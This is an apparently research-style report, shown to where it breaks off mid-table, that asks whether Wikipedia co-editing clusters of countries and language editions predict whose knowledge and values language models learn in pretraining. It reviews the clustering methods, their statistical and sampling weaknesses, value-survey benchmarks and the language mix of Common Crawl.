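# Do Wikipedia coverage clusters predict which countries' knowledge and values a language model absorbs in pretraining?

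## What does the question ask, and what would count as a yes?

Large language models learn to generate text from enormous collections of writing, mostly web pages, that often include Wikipedia. Researchers have used Wikipedia's public edit history to work out which topics volunteer editors from different countries and languages write about, and have grouped countries and languages with shared interests into clusters. The question is whether those clusters help predict what a language model learns about each country, and whose moral and political outlook its answers resemble.

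Attitudes to abortion in Spanish-speaking countries are a good test case. In the Pew Research Center report *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026), 27% of adults in Spain call having an abortion morally unacceptable, compared with 53% in Argentina and 60% in Mexico. The range is wider among English-speaking countries, from 20% in the United Kingdom to 86% in Nigeria. The samples were nationally representative, but Pew interviewed people by phone in Spain and face to face in Mexico and Argentina. That difference may explain a little of the gap between Spain and the other two countries, but hardly a gap of 26 points or more.

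If someone asks a model the abortion question in Spanish without naming a country, the answer may be closer to the views of one of these publics than to those of the others. A question about what most Mexicans think gets a claim about Mexico, which may be right or may actually describe Spain. The same problem arises with everyday knowledge. For a benchmark of such knowledge, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, took a question about the most common snack for American schoolchildren and replaced the U.S. with Australia, which may change the right answer even though the language stays the same.

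### An edition is not a country

Wikipedia had 348 active language editions in December 2026. Each is written separately in one language by its own volunteers, and its articles need not be translations from English. All editions share a few principles, such as writing from a neutral point of view. Beyond those, each community makes its own rules, including rules on notability, which is the test of whether a topic deserves an article.

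Under English Wikipedia's notability guideline, editors presume that a topic merits an article if it passes either a general test or a subject-specific one and no other policy excludes it. Fame and popularity do not determine whether a topic qualifies, and editors may still merge a qualifying topic into a broader article. Other language editions can set different criteria, so a regional dish may have a long article in one edition and none in another for reasons that have little to do with how many people eat it.

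Wikipedia has editions for languages, not countries. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, requires a new edition's language to be too distinct to share an existing edition. This usually rules out regional dialects, and the committee that decides does not consider political differences. Wikimedia also asks for enough fluent speakers to sustain a community. Editors in Madrid, Mexico City and Buenos Aires therefore all write for one Spanish edition and have to agree on one article about abortion. Serbo-Croatian, by contrast, has four editions, one under that name and one each for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. Readers may also prefer an edition in another language, as in the Netherlands, where the English edition is more popular than the Dutch one.

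Co-editing means that editors from two countries, or in two language editions, work on articles about the same topic. A co-editing cluster is a group of countries or editions whose editors do this more often than expected by chance. Researchers have published maps of such clusters, and *Wikipedia Editing Shows That Different Countries Have Different Sets of Interests*, in Smithsonian magazine, describes one. In the opening case, a map of editions cannot separate Spain from Mexico, because both belong to the same edition. Only a map that uses the editors' locations could separate them.

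### How text becomes a model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error at that point is −log p, which is small when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average error, and repeats this over the whole collection of training text.

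A country can affect the result of pretraining only through how much text there is, who wrote it, how often it recurs and what other text it resembles. In this report, saying that a model "knows" something means only that its answers match what local people say, and saying that it has "values" means only that its answers are closer to one public's survey answers than to another's.

The pretraining corpus is the collection of text a model is trained on, and developers measure it in tokens. For example, *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.1 further pretrained on 300 billion tokens of Spanish, English and Portuguese, with a significant portion from Latin American countries. Developers build most open corpora by filtering Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and adding smaller curated sources such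 as Wikipedia in proportions that vary by corpus.

*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) examined three older multilingual models. Two of them, mBERT and XLM, were trained only on Wikipedia articles, and the third, XLM-R, on 2.5 terabytes of filtered Common Crawl. Wikipedia's editors selected and wrote all the training text for the first two, but they influence a model like XLM-R less directly. Wikipedia clusters can predict such a model's behaviour only if the wider web has similar strengths and gaps, or if Wikipedia influences the model more than its share of the training data suggests.

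A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model. The public rarely uses one, because companies first put it through post-training, which uses instructions, examples and people's preferences to shape how the model answers. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* notes that no established principles govern post-training and that each company follows its own priorities. This makes it harder to tell where a model's values come from. If a chatbot sounds like a liberal Californian, the cause may be the pretraining corpus or the company's choices in post-training, and Wikipedia clusters are relevant only to the corpus.

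### Knowledge and confusion

A cluster might predict how much a model knows about a country, which countries it confuses or treats alike, and whose values it expresses. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own measure.

A model's knowledge of a country is usually measured by the share of questions about that country that it answers as local people do. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) built such a test, *BLEnD*, from 500 question templates on food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. They asked people from 16 countries and regions, normally five per question in each place, and count a model's short answer as correct if any local respondent gave it. Clusters would predict knowledge if countries in the same cluster had more similar scores than countries in different clusters.

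Language and circularity can both distort the measure. A model may know a fact about India but fail to express it in Hindi, so *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) averages a model's scores for each nation across all the test's languages to separate knowledge of a nation from skill in its language. Circularity arises when researchers draw their questions from Wikipedia. The test then favours topics that Wikipedia's editors thought worth covering, which makes Wikipedia coverage look like a better predictor than it is. Myung and colleagues had people write their questions by hand, partly because encyclopedias seldom record details such as what a family keeps in the backyard. *Leveraging Wikidata*, as its title indicates, starts from Wikipedia's sister database, so a correlation between its results and Wikipedia coverage is weaker evidence than one found with Myung and colleagues' questions.

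A model's wrong answers show which countries it confuses. The multiple-choice part of Ousidhoum and colleagues' benchmark offers four options, each from a different country or region, so each wrong choice can be traced to a particular place. Over many questions, the choices fill a table whose rows are the countries in the questions and whose columns are the countries that supplied the chosen answers. If clusters matter, errors should be more common between members of the same cluster, after correcting for which countries' answers were offered.

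Vocabulary allows a finer test. Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, asks ten models where people use each of 934 lexical items, as a dialect survey would ask its informants. The language stays constant and only the country varies.

However, a model that gives the same answer for two countries may be right, because people in those countries may also answer alike. When Myung and colleagues compared people's answers, Spain and Mexico were among the most similar pairs, as were the United States and the United Kingdom. Confusion is therefore the amount by which the model's answers for two countries are more similar than people's answers.

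### Whose values, and under what instruction

The measure of a country's values is the World Values Survey, which repeatedly asks national samples about religion, family, politics and morals. According to *World Values Survey (WVS)*, from the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, the survey has covered more than 120 countries since 1981, and its eighth and latest wave began in January 2024. Most work on language models still uses the seventh wave. According to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*, the joint data from that wave and the Study's own European survey cover more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions, interviewed between 2017 and 2022.

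Researchers often reduce these answers to a position on the Inglehart-Welzel map. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the role of religious doctrine in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to relatives. Answers to ten survey questions determine a country's position on the map.

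The map is convenient but rather coarse. Some later analyses, including one that Welzel co-wrote, suggest that a single axis might work about as well as two. The World Values Survey describes the general drift towards the upper right as an "emancipatory moral progression", but the map can be used to measure differences between countries without accepting that judgement. National averages also hide disagreement within countries, such as the 40% of Mexicans who did not call abortion unacceptable.

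With the yardstick in hand, one can ask a model for its answers in two quite different ways. Default values are the positions a model takes when the prompt names no country or persona. Simulated values are the answers it gives when told to reply as a citizen of a named country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) uses both. Its first prompt asks the model to answer the ten map questions as an "average human being", with variants such as "typical person" to check that the wording does not drive the result. Its second asks for an average human being born and living in a particular country, and goes through 107 countries and territories in turn. Each set of answers becomes a point on the map, and the gap between model and country is the ordinary straight-line distance:

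d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) plots the same comparison country by country, with one point each for the generic prompt, the country prompt and the human respondents. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares whole distributions of answers on 101 questions instead of positions on the map. This method is safer when two countries are close together on the map but disagree about one issue, such as abortion.

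Clusters would have to predict different things for default and simulated values. A model has one set of default values, so the test is whether they are systematically closer to those of countries in some clusters than in others. Simulated values vary with the country the model is told to imitate, so the test is whether its errors move towards other countries in the same cluster, for example when it is told to answer as a Mexican. Simulation is also close to plain knowledge, since a model can report what Mexicans tend to say without leaning that way when nobody mentions Mexico. Success at predicting one kind of value is therefore poor evidence of success at predicting the other.

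### The standard for a yes

For a yes, clusters must predict the three outcomes better than simpler measures do. Some correlation is almost certain, because countries with many people online tend to have more Wikipedia editors and also more newspapers, forums and shops on the web. A cluster of such countries could match a model's strengths but predict them no better than a count of web pages would. The simpler measures include the amount of web text in a country's language, the number of documents that name the country, and internet penetration, which is the share of a population that is online. *Implicit bias in digital health* considers internet penetration in connection with how models represent health attitudes.

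For pairs of countries i and j, one could write the test as a regression:

S(i,j) = b₀ + b₁C(i,j) + b₂L(i,j) + b₃T(i,j) + b₄D(i,j) + error

S is how similar the model's results are for the two countries. C is 1 if they share a cluster and 0 if not, and L is 1 if they share a language and 0 if not. T measures how close the countries are in the amount of web text in their languages, and D measures how close they are in the number of documents that name them. The claim about Wikipedia depends on b₁, the coefficient on C. If b₁ is large when C is the only predictor but falls to zero once L, T and D are added, the clusters were only an indirect measure of language and quantity of text. For confusion and simulated values, the equation should also include how similar people's answers are in the two countries.

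Ordinary significance tests mislead on such data. Fifty countries make 1,225 pairs, but each country appears in 49 of them, so one unusual country can distort 49 data points. Researchers who work with pairs therefore often use the multiple regression quadratic assignment procedure (MRQAP). It runs the regression on the real data, then reruns it hundreds or thousands of times, each time shuffling the country labels of a data matrix in the same way for rows and columns. A coefficient counts as significant if shuffled data rarely produce one as large. A good fit to known countries doesn't show that the equation can predict new ones, so a stricter test is to leave some countries out, fit the equation on the rest, and check whether cluster membership improves the forecast for the missing ones.

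The choice of countries matters as much as the statistics, because countries that share a language are more informative than countries that each have their own. Arora and colleagues matched 13 languages to one country each, such as Greek to Greece and Vietnamese to Vietnam, and acknowledged that people speak these languages over wider regions. The match suits a comparison with national surveys, but a difference between Greece and Vietnam could then come from the country, the language or the amount of text in that language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* includes several countries for some languages, with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico for Spanish, Egypt, Jordan and Morocco for Arabic, and Great Britain, Kenya and the United States for English. Within each group, the total amount of text in the language is the same for every country, so it cannot explain a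 difference between them, although the number of documents that name each country still could.

This standard suits a question about prediction. If a count of the web documents that name a country forecasts a model's behaviour just as well without the clusters, the clusters aren't needed for the forecast. The same standard would be seriously flawed in a study of causes, because Wikipedia may itself cause part of what the rival measures pick up. When Wikipedia covers a country well, bloggers, journalists and translators have more material to copy, and the web then holds more documents that name that country. Holding the number of documents constant would hide this influence of Wikipedia's editors.

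## How were countries and languages grouped by what Wikipedia editors work on?

The co-editing clusters come mainly from two studies by overlapping teams. *Mapping bilateral information interests using the activity of Wikipedia editors* (Karimi, Bohlin and colleagues, 2015) grouped countries by the articles their editors worked on. *Linguistic neighbourhoods* (Samoilenko, Karimi and colleagues, 2016) did the same for language editions, drawing on a much larger share of the editing.

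### From edits to links between countries

Karimi and colleagues began with the English edition, which then had about 10 million articles, including redirects and duplicates. They randomly sampled 6,285,753 of these and collected the complete edit history of each, in English and in every other edition that the English page linked to. They then merged the histories, so that an edit to the German article on Vienna and an edit to the English one counted as work on the same topic. The merged data held about 140 million edits.

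The researchers needed an editor's IP address to place an edit in a country. This number identifies an internet connection, and databases can match it to a location. Wikipedia published it only for people who edited without an account, so the researchers had to leave out all edits by registered editors, about 70% of the total. That would leave roughly 42 million edits with a known location.

For each article, they counted the edits from every country. If editors in country i made k_i edits and editors in country j made k_j, the link between the two countries for that article has the weight

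w = k_i × k_j

On this measure alone, countries with many editors would have heavy links to everyone, whatever their interests. Karimi and colleagues therefore worked out what weight chance would produce. They assumed that each edit came from a country drawn at random, with a probability equal to that country's share of all edits (p_i or p_j). For an article with n edits, the expected weight is

μ = n(n − 1) p_i p_j

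The formula follows from counting pairs of edits. The weight w is the number of ways to pick one edit from country i and one from country j. An article with n edits has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different edits, and the probability that a pair comes from i and j, in that order, is p_i p_j.

A z-score then expresses how far the actual weight lies above or below the expected one, in units of the standard deviation σ, which measures the typical size of chance variation:

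z = (w − μ) / σ, where σ² = n(n − 1) p_i p_j [(6 − 4n) p_i p_j + (n − 2)(p_i + p_j) + 1]

For example, two countries' editors might make 10% and 5% of all edits, and account for 3 and 2 of the 10 edits to one article. The weight is 3 × 2 = 6. The expected weight is 10 × 9 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.45. The square bracket comes to −0.17 + 1.2 + 1 = 2.03, so σ² is about 0.91 and σ about 0.96. The z-score is (6 − 0.45) / 0.96, or about 5.8, far more than chance would usually produce. If one of the two countries had made no edits to the article, the weight would be zero and the z-score about −0.47. About twelve such articles would cancel out the one that both countries edited.

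The researchers added up the z-scores over all articles for each pair of countries. By chance alone, the total would average zero with a standard deviation of √L, where L is the number of articles. They linked two countries only if their total exceeded 3.52√L, about 8,825 for this sample, and used the excess as the strength of the link. Running many tests produces some false positives, so they divided the customary 5% error rate by 234, the number of countries, which gives the cutoff of 3.52. This correction is fairly lenient, because the 234 countries form 27,261 pairs, and dividing by the number of pairs would have raised the cutoff to about 4.6. About one in ten pairs, 2,847 in all, were linked.

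The method handles differences in size between large countries well, but a single article can distort its results for very small ones. Suppose one territory made about four of the 42 million edits, or one in ten million, and another country made one in a thousand. By the formula above, a single ten-edit article with one edit from each place has a z-score of about 10,500, which is more than the threshold for the whole sum. One article has far less influence on the link between countries with as many editors as Spain and Mexico. Karimi and colleagues checked their approximation with a simulation, but they used Great Britain and Germany, where this problem does not arise. The problem may explain why the Pacific island of Niue shares a cluster with Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland.

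### Eighteen clusters of countries

Karimi and colleagues used an algorithm called Infomap to find clusters in the network. It simulates a walker who moves from country to country and is more likely to follow a strong link than a weak one. The walker spends long stretches inside groups of countries with strong links to one another, and Infomap identifies those groups as clusters. The researchers acknowledge that two countries can end up in the same cluster mainly because both have strong links to a third. Shared membership is therefore weaker evidence of common interests than a direct link.

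Infomap divided the 234 countries into 18 clusters. One contains 19 Spanish-speaking countries and territories in the Americas, including Mexico and Argentina. Spain is in a different cluster, with Portugal, Brazil, Angola, Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau and Andorra. Spain, Mexico and Argentina divide the same way in their answers on abortion, but this single match is weak evidence because the three countries also differ in distance, income and history.

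Countries where English is a main or official language are spread over several clusters. The United States and Canada are grouped with Bermuda, the Bahamas and much of the English-speaking Caribbean. The United Kingdom is grouped with Ireland, and Australia and New Zealand with the Pacific islands. Nigeria and Ghana are in a West African cluster where most other members, such as Senegal and Ivory Coast, use French. Kenya and Uganda are in an East African cluster. It would be more interesting if a model trained mostly on English text reproduced these clusters than if it reproduced only the borders between languages.

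The largest cluster has 29 members and covers the Middle East and North Africa, but it also includes India, Nepal, Bhutan, Sri Lanka and Israel. These additions make religion, which Karimi and colleagues suggest as a plausible reason for the cluster, a less convincing explanation. Migration may partly explain the grouping, because many people from South Asia work in the Gulf states, and an Indian who edits an article about Kerala from Dubai counts as an editor in the United Arab Emirates.

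Another cluster contains all fifteen former Soviet republics, several of them mostly Muslim, plus Romania and Turkey. The researchers describe it as Russia and Orthodox countries in Eastern Europe, but the Orthodox countries Greece, Serbia and Bulgaria are in a Balkan cluster with Croatia and Albania. Both clusters fit a shared political past better than a shared church.

Karimi and colleagues also looked at which articles contributed most to the links between two pairs of countries. For Germany and Austria, the top ten included Christina Stürmer, an Austrian singer who is popular in Germany, and the town of Klagenfurt. For Sweden and Norway, they included a talk-show host, a football manager and *dansband*, a style of Scandinavian dance music. The Swedish-Norwegian list also contained crane flies and boyoz, a Turkish pastry, which seem to be there only because a few editors were enthusiastic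 about them. Most of the topics are regional popular culture. Such overlap could plausibly help predict whether a model knows what people in a region watch and listen to, but its connection with attitudes to abortion is much less obvious.

### How much do language and religion explain?

Karimi and colleagues ran an MRQAP regression on pairs of countries to find out what explained the links between them. Shared language alone explained 13% of the variation in link strength. Adding shared religion raised this to 19%, adding geographical distance to 20%, adding colonial ties to 21% and adding trade to 22%. These increments depend partly on the order in which the researchers added the factors. Neighbouring countries often share a language, so distance would have explained more if they had added it first.

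All five factors were statistically significant, and the researchers ranked them by how clearly each coefficient differed from zero. Language came first, followed by religion, distance, colonial ties and trade. Ranking them by coefficient size gives a different order. In the full model, a colonial tie has a coefficient of 4.35, a shared religion 2.44 and each shared language 0.74. A colonial tie therefore goes with a much stronger link, but few pairs of countries have such a tie, so it explains little of the overall variation.

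The measures behind these figures are crude. The religion variable equals 1 if two countries share a religion and 0 if they do not. It doesn't measure how devout people are, how large religious minorities are or what believers think. Spain and Mexico both have a Catholic tradition and would presumably score 1, although the shares of people who call abortion unacceptable differ by 33 percentage points.

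To compare languages, the researchers counted how many are spoken in both countries. Samoilenko's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Cultural Neighbourhoods, or approaches to quantifying cultural contextualisation*, retells both studies and gives the example of Sweden and Finland. They score 5, for Finnish, Swedish, Northern Saami, Tornedalen Finnish and a Romani language of Finland. Two countries where everyone spoke only Spanish would score 1. A better measure, based on how many people in each country can read the same text, might well explain more than 13%.

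The colonial variable covers only relationships since 1900. It includes Portugal and Angola but leaves out Portugal and Brazil, which separated in 1822, and Spain and Mexico, which separated in 1821. The regression therefore understates the effect of colonial history, which Karimi and colleagues mention as an explanation for the cluster of Portugal, Angola and Brazil.

They also chose the five factors after looking at the map, then tested them on the same data. This is a reasonable way to explore a new dataset, but it makes a good fit more likely, so a fresh sample of articles would have given a stronger test.

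### The same method applied to language editions

Samoilenko and colleagues avoided two of the main weaknesses of the country map. They sampled articles from each edition separately instead of starting from English, and they could include registered editors because they didn't need to know where editors were. They covered the 110 large editions that met their criteria for age and language code. Within these, they used articles that people, not bots (automated editing programs), created between 2005 and 2013. After removing duplicates, they had 3,066,736 topics.

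They first checked on a smaller sample of 200,748 topics whether editions overlap more than chance would predict. English shared 45% of topics with German and the same share with French, while their model of chance predicted 15%. Chance could explain the overlap in only about 11% of pairs of editions. Japanese, though one of the ten largest editions, shared noticeably fewer topics with the other large ones.

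For the main analysis, the researchers replaced countries with editions in the formulas for the link weight and the z-score. Almost every pair of editions passed the threshold, so the clusters depend on the strength of the links, not on which links exist. Infomap produced 21 clusters of two or more languages and left nine languages ungrouped: English, Simple English (a separate edition in basic vocabulary), Portuguese, Scots, Swahili, Yoruba, Mongolian, Burmese and Malagasy.

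Samoilenko and colleagues took the isolation of English to mean that English speakers share few interests with other communities. That is hard to reconcile with English and German having an overlap three times larger than chance. In her thesis, Samoilenko changed the wording in one place to "little uniqueness in interest similarity", which fits the numbers better because an edition that overlaps with almost every other edition may have no especially close neighbours. The edition map therefore does not predict which other communities' interests a language model's English text should resemble.

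The two maps often place a country and its main language in different company:

| Country and language | Others in the country's cluster, from Karimi and colleagues | Others in the language's cluster, from Samoilenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, Spanish | Portugal, Brazil, Angola, Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau, Andorra | Catalan, Galician, Basque, Aragonese, Asturian |
| Portugal, Portuguese | Spain, Brazil, Angola, Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau, Andorra | None |
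| United States, English | Canada, Bermuda, Palau, the Bahamas and other Caribbean islands | None |
| Germany, German | France, Switzerland, Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and others | Low Saxon |
| India, Hindi | Arab states, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and others | Sanskrit, Tamil, Bengali, Nepali, Sinhalese and others |
| Vietnam, Vietnamese | China, Japan, Indonesia, Thailand and others | Turkish, Persian, Arabic, Urdu and others |

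The Spanish edition is closest to the editions in Spain's other languages, even though most Spanish speakers live in Latin America. Many people who edit in Catalan or Basque also speak Spanish, which would produce this result whatever Mexican and Argentine editors do. A forecast based on the edition map would therefore tie Spanish text to Spain, while one based on the country map would tie Mexico to Argentina. Anyone using the Wikipedia clusters to predict a model's behaviour has to choose between the maps before looking at the model.

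Some clusters are hard to explain. Haitian Creole is grouped with Serbian and Croatian, Georgian with Quechua, and Afrikaans with Amharic. Samoilenko and colleagues attribute the cluster of Arabic, Persian, Turkish and Urdu partly to a common religious tradition, but Vietnamese has the strongest links of any language in that cluster. Small editions with few active editors probably account for several of these oddities, but not for the position of Vietnamese.

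The researchers tested five explanations: the number of people who speak both languages, how closely related the languages are, religion, distance, and a "gravity" measure that is high for large populations living close together. Together, these explained 14.6% of the variation. On its own, bilingualism explained 7% and language family 5%. The paper's abstract also lists religion among the best explanations, but religion explained only 2% on its own, and leaving it out lowered the combined total to 13.3%. A second, Bayesian method also favoured bilingualism and language family.

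Here too, the coding of religion limits the conclusions. Samoilenko and colleagues gave each language a single religion, the most common one in the countries where it is the main language, using broad categories such as Christian, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist. Polish, Greek and Danish all count as Christian, although their speakers are mostly Catholic, Orthodox and Lutheran respectively. Arabic and Persian both count as Muslim. A weak result for religion could therefore mean that religion matters little, or that differences within Christianity and Islam matter but the categories are too broad to show them.

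For each country, the measure of bilingualism multiplies the share of people who speak one language by the share who speak the other. If half of a country spoke only the first language and half only the second, the result would be 25%, although nobody was bilingual. The variable therefore measures whether two languages have many speakers in the same country. This may affect which topics editors choose even if none of them are bilingual, because they share politics, television and sport.

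### Missing editors and missing topics

The country map uses only the roughly 30% of edits made by people without accounts, so it leaves out the interests of registered editors, who write much of the text a model reads. The two groups may differ. Karimi and colleagues note that some editors without accounts are vandals, while many of the most active registered editors do administrative work or specialise in particular topics.

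In *Multilinguals and Wikipedia Editing*, Hale (2014) studied 55,568 active registered editors using a month of edits to 46 large Wikipedia editions. About 15% worked in more than one edition, and they made 30% of the edits. Roughly a quarter of these multilingual editors always worked on the same topics in each language, while just over 40% worked on different ones. For multilingual editors whose main edition was not English, the second edition was most often English.

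Registered bilingual editors could make countries look more alike by carrying topics across languages, but they could also make them look less alike. Kim and Oh (2021), in *Topical Interest and Degree of Involvement of Bilingual Editors in Wikipedia*, found that bilingual editors of the English edition tend to work on local topics closely related to their other language. If that is typical, adding registered editors might make the country clusters more distinct. Nobody can check this because registered editors' locations are not public.

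The second gap is that the country map samples only topics with an English Wikipedia article. Many topics have none. Samoilenko and colleagues cite an overlap of only 51% between the English and German editions. *Temporal patterns of preferences through Wikipedia editing in different languages* (Villamil Carrillo and Gandica, 2026) cites an earlier count by Brent Hecht and Darren Gergle, in which over 74% of topics across 25 editions existed in just one language.

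The missing topics are probably the most local ones. A regional festival with an article only in Spanish might have many edits from Mexico and Peru and none from Spain. Those edits would be good evidence of how interests differ among Spanish-speaking countries, but the article cannot appear in a sample that starts from English. Samoilenko and colleagues' sample can include it, but they count all its edits as Spanish-language edits, whichever country they came from.

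Both regressions also leave most of the variation unexplained, 78% for countries and 85% for editions. Only this unexplained part can improve a forecast of a model's behaviour that already includes language and religion, because clusters fully explained by those factors would add no information. But it mixes real common interests with coincidences such as the crane flies, and neither study separates the two by checking whether the same links appear in two independent samples.

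### Shared attention is not agreement

The link weight counts edits regardless of what they do, so an edit war can look like an exceptionally strong common interest. Adding a paragraph and deleting it each add one to the count for the editor's country. If people in the two countries of the worked example revert each other's changes to an article 20 times each, there are 40 edits in all. The weight is then 400, the expected weight is 7.8 and the z-score is about 58, ten times as high as for the quiet article with five edits between them.

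Many pairs of countries with a history of conflict share a cluster, including India and Pakistan, Israel and its Arab neighbours, Serbia and Croatia, Armenia and Azerbaijan, and Russia and Ukraine. These countries are also neighbours with much common history, so rivalry may not be why they cluster together. But a researcher who assumed that countries in the same cluster have similar values would have to treat these pairs as like-minded.

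*Global Patterns of Knowledge* (Matsui, Toriumi and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that disputes contribute to the counts. It found that edits by people who edit a lot were more likely to be undone by others on conspiracy theories and controversial subjects, but less likely on science and cooking. The most active people on contested topics thus seem to spend part of their effort on disagreement, and countries' values are most likely to differ on those topics.

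Two communities may also describe the same topic differently without openly disagreeing, particularly if each writes in its own edition. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, compared articles on 150 topics in 20 editions. He used software that represents texts with similar content by similar lists of numbers, and measured the distance between articles on the same topic. The software handles some language pairs better than others. Even for neutral topics such as chemical elements, numbers and colours, the average distance was 3.6 times as large for one pair as for another. Chen therefore subtracted each pair's average distance on the neutral topics from its distance on the other topics.

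After this correction, articles on religion still differed significantly more than the neutral ones when measured with LaBSE, the main language software he reports. Two editions can therefore cover the same religious topic but give readers different accounts of it. Their editors don't necessarily disagree, since one article may discuss Catholic practice and another Orthodox practice. But knowing which topics two editions share is not enough to know what a model would read about them.

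The gap matters more for values than for knowledge. If editors in India and Pakistan both work hard on English articles about Kashmir, a model will probably have plenty of text about the dispute to learn from, whichever side each editor takes. But this activity doesn't show whether the model will sound more like Indians or Pakistanis. To predict that, we would need to know which side's wording survived in the articles and how the rest of the web treats the subject.

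The clusters could still correlate with values, even if co-editing has no effect of its own, because language, religion and history influence both what people edit and how they answer surveys. If a model's answers matched the clusters for this reason, a direct measure of religion or history would probably predict them better.

### Newer maps

Matsui and colleagues made the most extensive recent map, using edits from 2001 to 2024 in more than 150 Wikipedia editions. The data cover about 450,000 article titles on science, cooking, conspiracy theories and controversial subjects. They borrowed a method from the study of trade, in which a country specialises in a product if that product makes up an unusually large share of its exports. They replaced countries with editions and products with articles.

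The groups depended on the subject. Most editions concentrated on similar science articles. On conspiracy theories, the 80 editions that Matsui and colleagues compared fell into two groups, one with major European and Asian languages and the other with smaller European, South Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Across broader categories, editions also agreed more in science and technology and were more divided in culture and history. The 2015 and 2016 maps combine all subjects in one set of clusters, which averages over these differences. If clusters influence what a model learns, the effect should be weakest in science and strongest in culture and history. Matsui and colleagues expect models to inherit this pattern, but they did not test any models.

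They found no consistent trend in the similarity between editions over the years, which gives some support for using a map from 2015 with a model from 2026. They also tried to predict which articles editors would create next from what each edition already specialised in. The predictions were poor and became worse over time, even though the researchers had more data. If an edition's profile is a weak guide to its own next articles, it is unlikely to be a precise guide to what a language model learns from many other kinds of text.

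Other measures produce different groups. Villamil Carrillo and Gandica compared eleven editions by the share of edits in 13 broad categories, such as sport and religion, and by the hours of the week at which people edited each category. Russian and Chinese were similar on both measures, while German and French were similar only in their weekly editing patterns. The 2016 map instead groups Russian with Polish and Ukrainian, and Chinese with Japanese and Korean. These results need not conflict, because two editions can devote the same share of edits to sport but write about entirely different players. Overlap in articles is the more relevant measure for predicting what a model knows.

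*Quantifying knowledge synchronisation in the 21st century* (2022) compares how editions connect articles and categories on scientific concepts. According to Villamil Carrillo and Gandica, it covers 59 editions and finds that social and economic ties explain similarity better than distance. In Karimi and colleagues' regression, however, trade was the weakest of the five factors. Economic ties may matter more for scientific topics than for singers and talk-show hosts.

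Villamil Carrillo and Gandica also ended their data at about 2010 because the Wikimedia Foundation began campaigns around then to fill gaps between editions. Articles written for a campaign are weaker evidence of what a community cares about. Both earlier maps include later edits, so this objection applies to them as measures of culture. It matters less for language models, because a model learns from an article in the same way whatever the author's motive for writing it.

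### Why a new country map will be harder to make

None of these newer studies groups countries by their editors' locations. Doing so requires the IP addresses of people who edit without logging in, which Wikipedia has since stopped publishing. The Signpost (2020), a newspaper by Wikipedia volunteers, reported that the Wikimedia Foundation's lawyers no longer considered it permissible to display these addresses.

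The Foundation's solution was the temporary account, which shows an automatic label such as "~2025-01234-78" in place of the address. The Signpost (2025) listed the English edition's launch for 4 November 2025. *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025) confirmed that launch within days. More than a thousand other wikis had already made the change.

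Administrators and some other trusted users can still see the IP addresses. Sifaoui (2025) explains in *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* that the privacy policy allows them to use the addresses only to deal with vandalism, harassment, spam and other violations. A study of national interests would therefore not qualify.

People still edit Wikipedia without accounts. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared the 30 days before and after temporary accounts were introduced on four large wikis, including the English and Spanish editions. The share of edits by people who had not logged in did not change significantly. Karimi and colleagues relied on these edits, but outsiders can no longer tell which country new ones come from. Researchers can repeat the study for earlier years,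 because those IP addresses remain in the public edit histories, but they cannot extend it to the newer text that future models will learn from.

Countries can still be mapped by what people there read, because the Foundation now publishes daily page views by country. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (2023) describes how it adds random noise to the figures so that nobody can work out what a particular person read. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) reports that a page needs at least 90 noisy views to appear under a country. This minimum removes many local topics, especially for countries with few readers. Page views also don't measure what people write, which is all a language model learns from. People in Spain and Mexico, for example, may read the same Spanish article on abortion without having written any of it.

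## How closely does the language mix of training text follow Wikipedia's?

Co-editing clusters describe Wikipedia, but most pretraining text comes from the rest of the web. Languages rank in much the same order on both, but their shares are very different. If the shares matched, it would at least be plausible that the web and Wikipedia also cover similar things.

### Pages, articles and people

English makes up about 41% of the pages in Common Crawl, and no other language reaches 7%. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, list the shares of 30 languages in the March 2026 crawl, but not Turkish, Persian or Russian. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives the Turkish and Persian shares from the July crawl, and *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier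 AI* (2026) gives the Russian share. The September crawl has a similar language mix. According to Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *XDecideBench*, English, German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese each had at least 4.2% of its pages, while Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu each had at most 0.36%.

The table compares these shares with Wikipedia's figures for December 2026. The English edition then had 7.3 million articles and about 252,000 accounts active in the past month. The last three columns show how many pages, articles and active accounts each language has for every 100 in English.

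| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Pages per 100 English | Articles per 100 English | Active accounts per 100 English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 15.4 | 29.3 | 6.6 |
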